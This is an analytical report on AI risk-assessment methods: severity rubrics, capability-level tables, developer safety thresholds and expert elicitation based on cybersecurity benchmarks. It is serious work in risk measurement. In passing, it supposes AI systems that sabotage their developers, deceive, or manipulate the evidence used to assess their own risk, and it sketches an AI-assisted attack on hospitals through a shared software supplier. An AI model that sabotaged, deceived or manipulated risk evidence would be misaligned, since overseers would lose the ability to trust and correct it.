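A threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion equates each death with $100,000. The usual rate in PRA for AI is $10 million per death, a hundred times higher, which would put the financial threshold at $10 trillion.

The implied dollar value of a death also varies within the Delphi rubric. "Substantial" harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, which is $1 million per death if casualties means deaths. In the original design, the catastrophic level started at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Six experts tested the rubric by thinking aloud as they filled it in, and they found this threshold too low because some AI risks were already thought to cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion, which raised the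 implied value of a life to $100,000. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level. One participant noticed this gap and asked which category to choose.

On this rubric, Katrina is "severe" by deaths and "catastrophic" by dollars, and here a misprint can't explain the difference. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, notes that experts "were instructed to use the highest severity level" when a risk could cause several types of harm. Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000 people, would therefore share the top level with threats to the existence of humanity.

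Some participants clearly used financial losses to reach the top severity level. One wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", presumably $100 billion divided by five years, and another made a similar argument about cyberattacks. Both added up many separate losses, which is a reasonable way to read a question about harm over five years, but most people picture something very different when they hear "catastrophe". A third pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each spent a year out of work, the loss would be $100 billion, even in a future where most people were flourishing. PRA for AI would rate a million year-long job losses only HSL-3.

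The engineers' case also raises the question of whether to count gross or net harm. If their former employers save $100 billion in wages, society may have lost little. Fraud also transfers money, from victims to criminals, although preventing it and cleaning up afterwards add real costs. Deaths have no such offsetting gain, so a rubric that counts gross losses will tend to overstate financial harm compared with deaths. One participant asked whether the study meant harm in absolute terms or compared with a world without AI, and the answer could change a rating by more than one level.

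Saeri and colleagues say that levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that experts may have focused on one kind, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify. They call 10% "a descriptive reference level" and warn that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across it. False information is already close to 10%, with an interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. Having 18 risks above 10% does not imply that at least one catastrophe is nearly certain, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts did not estimate the chance of at least one occurring.

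These warnings are easy to overlook. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, presented the result under a heading that called catastrophic AI risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The paper argues that many risk-governance frameworks would find a 10% chance over five years "intolerable", and cites US dam-safety guidelines. But such guidelines deal mainly with loss of life. A 10% chance of a million deaths would be intolerable under any of them, but a 10% chance of $100 billion in total scam losses over five years would not necessarily be. The published averages don't separate the two.

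Comparisons with other forecasts have the same problem. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree, to within a factor of ten, with estimates from forecasting platforms. The question they cite from the forecasting website Metaculus is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which implies $200 million per death, 2,000 times the rate in their own rubric. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Some of the gap must come from the difference in definition, and some may come from who made the forecasts, since specialists in a risk often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Nobody can tell how much each contributes without asking both groups the same question.

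This doesn't show that money was the experts' main worry. When all 272 chose up to three risks that concerned them most, they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%), which also rank high on severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth on severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing things that the rubric doesn't fully capture, or that risks outside their own fields came to mind more easily.

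### Rights, democracy and AI systems

Deaths, dollars and jobs can be counted, but for other harms the rubric's makers must decide which descriptions belong at the same level as which numbers. The results can be strange. In the Delphi rubric, "systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions" shares a level with losses of $1 million to $100 million. An authoritarian takeover and a privacy breach affecting just over a million people are both "severe", although breaches of that size are common and most countries would regard an authoritarian takeover as one of the worst events in their history.

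PRA for AI similarly lists both the Iraq War and Brexit among its reference examples for HSL-4. Many British voters don't consider Brexit a harm, and evidence about deaths or trade wouldn't make them agree with those who do.

Saeri and colleagues recognise the difficulty, asking how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression. They concede that authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that can't be removed, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million listed beside it. They say they needed a common rubric to compare such different risks, so they adapted the best they could find, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the researcher Simon Mylius. They suggest that a separate Delphi study could seek agreement on the levels themselves.

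A common scale is needed because a government that can't fund every safeguard has to rank unlike harms, and without a rubric each expert would weigh them privately, in a way nobody could inspect. But that need doesn't justify any particular way of equating deaths, money and lost rights. A second Delphi could show whether the experts agree on placing lock-in at the same level as a million deaths or 100 million. If they don't, the disagreement is about values, and averaging their answers would hide it.

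The rubric did not work for possible harm to AI systems. The study included "AI welfare and rights" among its 24 risks, but none of the ten areas of harm covered AI systems. The instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Many found this hard, and the experts disagreed about whose harm they were rating. One expert thought current systems very probably had no welfare to harm, but expected people who believed otherwise to make damaging decisions. Another put the chance that the risk "is nothing" above 99.999%, but added that if AI systems could suffer, people might cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has.

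On a five-level scale, that second answer looks almost the same as "negligible", because it puts nearly all the probability on that level and the top level can't show how much worse than a million deaths the remaining case would be. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and cautioned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

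### Worst harm, separate scores or stated rates

Letting the worst harm set the level, as the Delphi study did, is quick and ensures that a low death toll can't hide a financial disaster. But the column whose threshold is easiest to reach then decides the level, so a single threshold set too low can raise the rating of the whole scenario. The number of columns also matters. If a risk had an independent 2% chance of reaching the top level in each of ten areas, its chance of reaching it in at least one would be about 18%. Real harms overlap, which would lower that figure, but a rubric with more columns will still tend to rate more scenarios as catastrophic. An assessor who uses the rule should therefore record which kind of harm set the level.

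Scoring each kind of harm separately avoids having to set an exchange rate between them. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's table does this, although the highest score then becomes the overall rating. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reports of past incidents on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels. On such a scale, Hurricane Katrina would get one score for deaths and another for money. This records what happened most faithfully, but it doesn't help a regulator who can prevent only one of two disasters. The tracker also uses the same level names, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for all 13 kinds, so readers may compare them anyway.

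Ranking harms instead of scoring them still requires comparing unlike things. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks harms from AI incidents by order of severity alone, on the grounds that exact severity scores are often arbitrary. It adapts the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, to show how concentrated each kind of harm is. Ranking removes the need to say how much worse one level is than the next, but somebody still has to decide whether a given political harm ranks above or below a given injury.

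Stating a conversion rate between money and deaths makes the comparison explicit and reduces a dispute over the severity level to a dispute over one number, which readers can change. At $10 million per death, Katrina's $125 billion of damage equals 12,500 deaths. Adding the 1,800 actual deaths gives 14,300, which is HSL-3. Katrina stays at HSL-3 unless the rate is below about $3.3 million per death. At the Delphi study's rate of $100,000, it becomes HSL-4.

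Adding harms together also shows when an event is more severe than its separate ratings suggest. For example, an AI-caused accident with 600 deaths and $6.5 billion of damage is HSL-2 on both counts, but the total is equivalent to 1,250 deaths, well into HSL-3. Assessors have to avoid counting the same loss twice, for instance by entering lost wages both as damage and as job losses.

People won't generally agree on an exchange rate between deaths and harms to rights or democracy, but decisions seldom need an exact one. Suppose an AI-assisted attack that would kill 1,000 people and an AI-run voter suppression campaign are equally likely, and a regulator can afford to guard against only one. If guarding against each costs the same, the regulator only has to judge whether the voter suppression would be worse than 1,000 deaths. People will answer differently, but they will know what they disagree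 about, which they wouldn't if both harms were simply rated "severe".

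## What do capability-level tables tell an assessor about harm?

A capability-level table describes an AI system's abilities in stages, from no ability to more than any human has, whereas the severity and likelihood scales describe a harmful event the system might cause. Assessors can use the table to work out which kinds of harm a system makes possible, but not how likely those harms are, because that also depends on who uses the system, what it can access and whether its safeguards work.

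### Two nine-level tables

PRA for AI divides a system's abilities into about thirty capabilities and five areas of high-risk knowledge, and its workbook describes how they develop over nine levels. Wisakanto and colleagues print one example of each kind, "World Model Richness" (how well a system represents and predicts the world) and "Public Security & Critical Systems" (its knowledge of government, defence and infrastructure).

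| Level | World Model Richness | Public Security & Critical Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No meaningful model of the world | Processes political and security data without understanding it |
| 2 | Weak predictions about the physical world | Roughly classifies kinds of government and security threat |
| 3 | Accurately predicts the direct effects of its own outputs | Knows the basics of government, international relations and infrastructure, but little about how they interact |
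| 4 | Builds detailed models that combine several domains | Applies standard procedures; struggles with complex cases |
| 5 | Reasons about alternatives and long-term knock-on effects | Understands geopolitical strategy, military operations and weaknesses in infrastructure |
| 6 | Models what other intelligent agents believe and may do | Combines political, technical and social knowledge to forecast new global threats |
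| 7 | Reflects the fundamental nature of reality | Invents forms of governance, security and resilience beyond current limits |
| 8 | Extends its model to abstract or "transcendent" planes of existence | Understands "multi-civilization dynamics" |
| 9 | Has a self-contained model of the world that humans can't access | Knows more about the whole field than humanity does collectively |

### Finding the level where a new route opens

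Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to find "criticality levels", the points at which an increase in one ability makes a new kind of harm possible. Assessors find these with the bottleneck analysis from the hospital example, in which the assessors raised the model's software knowledge and held everything else fixed. Those assessors could now do the same with the model's knowledge of critical systems.

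At level 3, the model can describe what hospitals and their suppliers do but can explain little about how they depend on one another. At level 4, it can follow standard procedures, which might help the gang attack a single hospital. At level 5, it can identify weaknesses in infrastructure and analyse complicated cases, so it could point out that one small supplier's software runs in ten hospitals. If the gang would never have noticed this on its own, the larger attack becomes possible at level 5.

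The assessors then need to know which level the model has reached. If it is clearly below 5, they can argue that it lacks something the attack requires and lower the likelihood. But *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of ability give only lower bounds. A model that fails a test may have needed a better prompt or better tools. The gang can also supply what the model lacks. If one member used to work in hospital IT, the attack may already be possible with a level 3 model.

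The critical level can change while the model stays the same. Wisakanto and colleagues note that society may become more vulnerable to abilities that AI systems already have. If another forty hospitals buy the same supplier's software, an attack that once needed careful planning becomes easy to find by chance.

A higher capability level also doesn't always raise the likelihood level. Suppose the model rises to level 6 for world modelling and can now predict how the hospitals' technicians will respond. It advises the gang to destroy the backups first, which raises the chance of a two-week outage after a break-in from 8% to 30%. The likelihood of the whole scenario rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,300, which is still LL-5. The chance of a two-week outage after a break-in would have to pass 40% for the scenario to reach LL-6.

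A low capability level can also be dangerous. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish harms caused by competence, like the one discussed above, from harms caused by incompetence. If a regional health authority lets a level-4 model run emergency planning that requires level 5, patients may die because the model isn't good enough. So assessors need to compare a system's level with both the level a malicious plan requires and the level the system's legitimate job requires.

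### Where does a 2026 system belong?

OpenAI's model Astra is a good test case because the company has described one of its abilities quite specifically. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Here is how far that finding supports each claim in the upper half of the public-security table.

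| Level | Claim | Does OpenAI's finding support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Understands weaknesses in infrastructure | Partly: it covers software flaws, but not physical weaknesses |
| 5 | Understands geopolitical strategy and military operations | No evidence either way |
| 6 | Forecasts new global threats | No evidence, but forecasting questions could test it |
| 7 | Invents better forms of security and resilience | Not directly, because breaking a system is different from designing a safer one |
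| 8 | Understands multi-civilisation dynamics | It is unclear what would count as evidence |
| 9 | Knows more than humanity collectively | No human examiner could mark the test |

One assessor could reasonably choose level 5 because of the software flaws. Another could choose 4 because nothing here bears on military operations, and a third might think that an attacker this good must be at 7. They could all agree about what Astra can do and still choose different levels, because each level combines several abilities and the table has no rule for a system that has only some of them.

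The world-modelling table has a related problem. It puts predicting the effects of one's own outputs at level 3 and predicting what an opponent will do at level 6, which implies that a system must learn the first before the second. But AI abilities are uneven, and a model might correctly predict what a network's defenders will do, then run a command that wipes the data it was trying to steal. Wisakanto and colleagues emphasize this unevenness elsewhere in their paper, so it is odd that their scales don't account for it. Their bottleneck analysis uses the highest plausible level, which would put such a model at 6. That is the right choice when assessors are looking for dangerous uses, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to trust the model with a hospital's records.

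The top levels of both tables are of little use in assessing harm. No laboratory can test whether a system's picture of the world matches "the fundamental nature of reality", and it is hard to think of a harm that requires a system to reason about transcendent planes of existence. A system could be far better than any human at planning a cyberattack without coming near level 8.

Wisakanto and colleagues call the tables heuristics and "intuition pumps". They are useful for that purpose, because an assessor who reads down the public-security column will probably think of attacks that they would otherwise have missed. But the tables are weak as measurements, so an assessor who needs to record a level would do better to write down each claim separately, with the evidence for it, than to choose a single number for Astra.

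### Levels that come from tests

Other scales tie their levels more closely to things people can observe. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, are nine scales for abilities such as language, vision and problem solving. Each scale has five levels, with human-like ability at the top, and experts place AI systems on them using the available evidence. The OECD meant the indicators mainly to help governments think about matters such as jobs and education, so they don't mark where harm becomes possible. They also have no level above human ability, where some of the most worrying cyber abilities may lie.

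ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates both tasks and systems on 18 scales. It scores each task by how much it demands of each ability or kind of knowledge. A system's level on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Because tasks and systems share the same scales, researchers can predict whether a system will succeed at a task it hasn't tried. An assessor might score the steps of an attack this way, but the method was built on benchmark questions with known answers, and breaking into a hospital supplier is a much longer and messier task.

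Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a simpler procedure for security tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, recommends sorting tasks by difficulty, running each several times and plotting the success rate at each difficulty. The model's level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a chosen threshold, such as 10%. With invented results, it works like this:

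| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 96% | 80% | 45% | 12% | 4% | 0% |

The same model is at level 5 with a threshold of 10% but only at level 3 with a threshold of 50%. The right threshold depends on the harm. Criminals can retry, as the gang could with the safety filter, so a low threshold makes sense for misuse. Even 10% may be too high, because twenty independent attempts at a difficulty-6 task would give a 56% chance of at least one success. A hospital that needs the model to get things right the first time might want a threshold of 99%, which would put the model at level 1.

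Irregular also measures each skill separately, rather than placing several on one scale, and then checks whether the model has any of the combinations of skills that a given attack requires. A model that can only write convincing phishing emails can't attack a large company's network on its own. The risk is very different if it also has a basic ability to exploit flaws and move from one machine to another. Irregular leaves the decision about which combinations are sufficient to a separate study of each threat, but two assessors with the same test results and the same threshold would arrive at the same level.

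### The thresholds that AI companies use

The largest developers define their levels mostly by what a model would let people do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

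These descriptions are much closer to harm than "advanced understanding" because they specify the user, the task and the result. Anthropic's threshold for automated research even includes numbers. A model meets it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a doubled year.

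The remaining threshold, for AI systems that might sabotage their developers or users, depends partly on how people use a system. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, provided they also have a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. A company could therefore push a model over this threshold just by giving it more access, which a table of abilities alone would not show.

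But Anthropic doesn't fix the tests in advance. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has crossed a threshold. This may be unavoidable when tests go out of date within months, but it means that two assessors with the same results can disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, a problem that Irregular's procedure solves.

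OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open unprecedented routes. The definition of Critical is very close to a criticality level in PRA for AI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well.

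Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, with more evidence, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. An assessor should record which of these two statements a rating rests on, because the first is a precaution and the second is a finding about the model.

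Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* originally had only Critical Capability Levels, but in April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels below them. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the change, the new levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant. An earlier warning level is sensible when a model can go from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in under four weeks.

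Companies use all these levels to decide which safeguards to add, but the levels don't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. Suppose a model like Astra raised the chance that the gang in the hospital example breaks in and reaches all ten hospitals from 5% to 60%, while stronger safeguards cut the chance that a gang tries this and gets past them from 5% to 0.5%. The probability of the whole scenario would be 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.08, or about 1 in 4,200, which is close to the original 1 in 5,000. If criminals stole the model and removed the safeguards, the 0.5% would return to 5% or more and the scenario would become at least ten times as likely, even though the model's capability level would be the same.

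This is why Caputo and colleagues want assessors to also model users and deployment conditions. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity in numbers where possible, and consider cybersecurity a promising field for this because it has good records of past attacks. Where numbers aren't feasible, they suggest using scenarios, and they would use capability levels alone only if scenarios also fail.

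### Can experts turn a level into a probability?

The research organisation SaferAI tried this in a small pilot study. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" security puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty.

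In the scenario, a crime group attacks a large American company. It tricks an employee with a targeted email, gets into the company's systems, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware. They were to assume that the earlier steps had worked and that the group had full use of the model. For each of five Cybench tasks, they had to suppose that it was the hardest task the model could solve.

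The researchers told the experts that the chance without a language model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates. The format followed IDEA, a standard procedure for expert elicitation.

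Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left halfway through, so seven answered every question. The researchers excluded answers from two people who had misread the question, so the estimates for the harder tasks come from five people. The table shows the average revised estimates for the first four tasks, calculated from the published individual answers.

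| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Overall, Murray and colleagues estimated the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of that time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks.

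The two groups disagreed about what the puzzles mean. Group A thought that many crime groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B answered that real malware development involves many connected problems, that each puzzle isolates just one, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more puzzles wouldn't settle this, and they recommend experiments that compare people's performance on realistic tasks with and without a model.

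Discussion may have widened the gap between the groups. On the first task, most experts in both groups began with estimates between 25% and 35%. Each group then discussed that task separately. On the second task, before discussing it, group A's experts gave estimates from 35% to 55%, and group B's gave estimates from about 25% to 30%. With so few people this difference could easily be chance, but the pilot is better evidence of two competing arguments than of five independent opinions.

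Assessors have other reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The supplied 25% may have kept estimates low, and group B's answers never moved far from it. The time a human team needed was also an imperfect guide to difficulty. "Unbreakable" took humans almost three times as long as "Network Tools", yet group A gave it a slightly lower estimate, and one of its members described the task as more tedious than creative. Experts also disagreed about whether "can solve" meant solving a task once or every time.

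Much of this disagreement disappears for an assessor using PRA for AI, because every estimate from 25% to 65% falls in LL-8. Raising the estimate from 25% to 65% multiplies the probability of the whole scenario by only 2.6, which could move it by one likelihood level at most. But if a model helped equally with all three of the scenario's uncertain steps, it would multiply that probability by nearly 18. Safeguards would reduce the effect. If only one crime group in ten could get full use of the model, the average chance of success would be 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 25%, or 29%.

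Models can now do more than the pilot's "current" category describes. None of the eight models tested in the 2024 Cybench paper solved an unguided task that had taken humans more than 11 minutes. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the Cybench tasks it attempted, given up to 30 tries at each. On capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

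So the relevant estimate is now the 40–65% that the experts gave for a hypothetical model. To check it against real attacks, researchers would need to know how often crime groups try to build malware and fail, which the groups don't report.

### From benchmark results to a full risk estimate

SaferAI later extended the pilot from one step to whole scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers first estimate each quantity for a world without AI assistance, using past incidents where they can. A cybersecurity expert then reviews these baselines. The team deliberately falsified three figures, and one reviewer objected to all three.

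The researchers then pick a benchmark for each quantity and sort its tasks by difficulty. Few benchmarks record how long people take to solve the tasks, as Cybench does, so they use a language model to rank them. The model produces three rankings, one by scoring each task separately, one by repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and one by repeatedly picking the hardest. The researchers combine these and check the result against experts' rankings.

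Next, experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they estimate the quantity for a model that can solve that task but nothing harder. "Can solve" now means succeeding more than nine times out of ten, whereas the pilot left it ambiguous. Experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The researchers join these estimates into a curve, which they can use to find the estimate for any new model from its benchmark results.

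In the pilot, the five experts' average estimate was about 35% for a model whose limit is the 123-minute task and 48% for one whose limit is the 244-minute task. A straight line between those points gives 42% for a model whose limit is a task of about 184 minutes. The curve's main advantage is that no expert has to assess that model, which is useful when new models appear every few weeks.

Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time. The result is an estimate such as "there is a 10% chance that annual losses exceed $1 billion", which a regulator can compare with a limit. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, its makers have good reason to review it. Loss data could not show in the same way that a level-7 rating for world modelling was wrong.

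The method goes out of date quickly because it requires benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum. A curve can't distinguish between models that all solve every task. Cybench no longer meets this requirement, at least for models that get many attempts. Each replacement needs a new round of estimates, and one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so they probably understate the risk where a few rare events cause most of the harm. The ranges therefore leave out what matters most to an assessor worried about HSL-5 and HSL-6, and Murray and colleagues advise modelling such extremes separately.

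### Language models as estimators

Because suitable experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model in their place. The model first analyses a benchmark task and describes what else a system able to solve it could do. It then sets a plausible range for the probability, reviews its estimate for over- or underconfidence, and checks whether the implied effect on real attacks makes sense. It does this five times, each in the role of a different cybersecurity expert, such as someone who stages mock attacks on large companies. The final estimate is the average of the five results.

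In the researchers' tests, the model could roughly estimate how hard a Cybench task was from its description. It gave higher probabilities when the assumed AI system was more capable, and its estimates changed in the right direction when the researchers varied the attackers' skill or the strength of the defences. Its estimates closely followed those of one of the pilot's two expert groups. When the researchers gave it results for the same AI systems on two different security benchmarks, its estimates of how much those systems help attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

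None of these checks compares an estimate with what happened, although an estimator that failed them would be useless. The two human groups disagreed, so matching one can't show that the model is right. The small difference between benchmarks shows only that the model is consistent, and assessors A and B were consistent too. Averaging five roles removes some random variation, but all five come from one model and will tend to share its mistakes.

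On a full risk model, the language model gave substantially lower estimates than the human experts of how much a system that had mastered Cybench would help attackers. The reason it gave was group B's argument that Cybench contains only capture-the-flag puzzles. That argument may well be correct, but the gap between the estimates means that an organisation could lower its risk estimate just by replacing its experts with a model.

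Using an AI model to assess AI risk can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy covers the possibility that AI systems will do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being able to manipulate evidence, and it calls for very high standards of proof in that case. A developer that uses a model to estimate the danger of that model's successor should at least have people repeat a random sample of the estimates without seeing the model's answers.

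## Do example scenarios guide assessors or anchor them?

An assessor can know every level of a scale and still fail to think of a way a system might kill someone. PRA for AI therefore supplies "plausible qualifiers", short example scenarios that show what harm at each severity level might look like for a given feature of an AI system. Its likelihood table also uses familiar events, such as dice rolls, as reference examples to give a sense of how small a probability is. Examples can help assessors start thinking, but they can also keep their thinking close to the example given. Several of the likelihood examples are also at the wrong level.

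### Harm from competence and harm from incompetence

The two rows of plausible qualifiers follow Wisakanto and colleagues' distinction between competence and incompetence. A hazard is competence-based if the system succeeds at something people don't want, such as the attack code in the hospital example, and incompetence-based if it fails at a task they want done, as with a faulty software update.

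Ordinary testing is better at finding incompetence than competence-based hazards, because a tester who knows the right answer can count how often the model misses it. To find a competence-based hazard, somebody first has to imagine what harmful thing the system might do well. Wisakanto and colleagues expect these hazards to cause the larger harms, so a team that relies on standard tests will tend to miss the more harmful hazards.

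A system can also combine the two. A model that plans well but is bad at foreseeing side effects may carry out a dangerous plan very skillfully. It isn't obvious which row such a case belongs in, and Wisakanto and colleagues concede that one could describe every failure as a design flaw. This ambiguity matters little if assessors use the distinction as a reason to search for each kind of risk separately, but it would matter more if somebody tried to estimate how much of a system's risk came from each.

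### Twelve examples for one ability

The workbook has a set of plausible qualifiers for each group of features. For the parts of society that a system could harm, such as ecosystems, it has one row of direct harms instead of two. The paper prints the set for "Reasoning", the ability to process information, draw inferences and solve problems. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Level | Harm from competence | Harm from incompetence |
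|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 | A new kind of scam steals about $20 million | The system relies on outdated or flawed reasoning, or damages its own abilities while trying to improve them |
| HSL-2 | A sizeable group becomes too dependent on the system and loses knowledge | Overconfident predictions cause systematic misjudgements and "additional tragic harms" |
| HSL-3 | Skilled planning enables a massive attack on infrastructure, or manipulated information in an emergency causes thousands of casualties | Flawed causal models lead to disastrous decisions in a financial market or nuclear plant |
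| HSL-4 | Progress outpaces human oversight and leads to devastating cyberattacks worldwide | Tunnel vision in a high-risk field causes side effects, such as contamination, worth $500 billion in losses |
| HSL-5 | The system pursues a goal and is hard to stop, or enables unprecedented oppression | The system governs much of the economy, misunderstands its aims and takes radical action |
| HSL-6 | The system creates new weapons of mass destruction or disempowers humanity | Leaders rely on its geopolitical advice, which overlooks crucial possibilities |

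These are useful prompts. An assessor reading down the columns may also notice that severity grows in the competence column mostly because the system becomes more able, and in the incompetence column mostly because people give it more authority, until it is running much of an economy or advising on war and peace. An assessor looking for severe harm from a mediocre system should therefore ask who depends on it.

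The examples are much weaker as a guide to scale, which is their other purpose. Only three of the twelve cells contain any figure. The HSL-1 examples for incompetence describe a faulty system but no harm to anyone. The HSL-2 example describes the harms as "tragic", which is the name of the level, so it doesn't help an assessor judge how bad a tragic harm is. The $500 billion example is better, and it fits HSL-4 whether that level starts at the printed $40 billion or at the $400 billion that most of the severity table implies.

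Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may experience "anchoring bias on predefined categories or examples" and so overlook risks that are unconventional or hard to imagine. The HSL-6 competence example, for instance, describes a system that acts largely on its own, with long-term planning and perhaps the ability to improve itself. An assessor might rule out HSL-6 for a model that lacks those abilities and only answers questions, even though such a model might help a terrorist group start a pandemic if the group did the long-term planning.

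Engineers make a similar mistake with sample designs. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineering students and professional engineers problems such as designing a bicycle rack or a spill-proof coffee cup. People who first saw a flawed sample design included more of its features in their own designs, including its flaws, than people who saw no sample. Designing a cup differs from imagining a disaster, but both tasks require people to search for possibilities that nobody has listed, and a vivid example can lead them to stop searching early.

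### Wrong examples in the likelihood table

The likelihood table gives two reference examples for each level from LL-8 to LL-1. Seven of these sixteen involve dice, coins or cards, so readers can work out the exact odds. Four of the seven are on the wrong level.

| Example | Printed level | Actual probability | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling a 6 | LL-8 | 1 in 6 | LL-8 |
| Seven heads in a row | LL-7 | 1 in 128 | LL-6 |
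| Two sixes on two dice, three times in a row | LL-6 | 1 in 46,656 | LL-4 |
| Straight flush on the initial deal | LL-5 | 1 in 72,193 | LL-4 |
| Four of a kind | LL-4 | 1 in 4,165 | LL-5 |
| Royal flush on the initial deal | LL-3 | 1 in 649,740 | LL-3 |
| Twenty heads in a row | LL-2 | 1 in 1,048,576 | LL-2 |

The chance of seven heads in a row is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, which is just below the 1 in 100 where LL-7 begins. The chance of a double six is 1 in 36, so the chance of three in a row is 1 in 46,656. Of the 2,598,960 possible five-card poker hands, 624 contain four of a kind and only 36 are straight flushes (40 with royal flushes, which doesn't change the level). The two poker examples seem to have been swapped, and switching them back would correct both. Six heads in a row (1 in 64) would fit LL-7, and three sixes in a row with one die (1 in 216) would fit LL-6.

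The likelihood of the sporting examples depends on the player. The table puts a home run at LL-8, but major league baseball players hit one in only about 3% of at-bats, which is LL-7. It puts fourteen free throws in a row at LL-7, which is right for a basketball player who makes 78% of free throws and so has a 3% chance of making fourteen straight. For a player who makes 85%, the same run would be LL-8, and for one who makes 70%, it would be LL-6.

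The table also puts a perfect game by a "mediocre bowler" at LL-6. A perfect game takes twelve strikes in a row, so the bowler would need to throw a strike between 56% and 68% of the time, which is too often for a mediocre bowler. A bowler who throws a strike 40% of the time has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of a perfect game, which is LL-4. The table puts winning "a major lottery jackpot" at LL-1, but a Powerball ticket in the United States has about a 1 in 292 million chance, which falls in the gap between LL-1 and LL-0.

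The third version of the paper still contains the errors. As of February 2026, the project page of Wisakanto and colleagues listed no correction, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment does not mention one among its planned updates to the workbook.

A wrong example does no harm to an assessor who uses only the numerical range. But under the framework, assessors should also set levels using "deltas from reference examples", which means starting from an example and judging how much more or less likely their scenario is. The hospital attack had a probability of 1 in 5,000, which is very close to the chance of being dealt four of a kind. An assessor who compared it with the four of a kind example would choose LL-4, while one who used the numerical range would choose LL-5.

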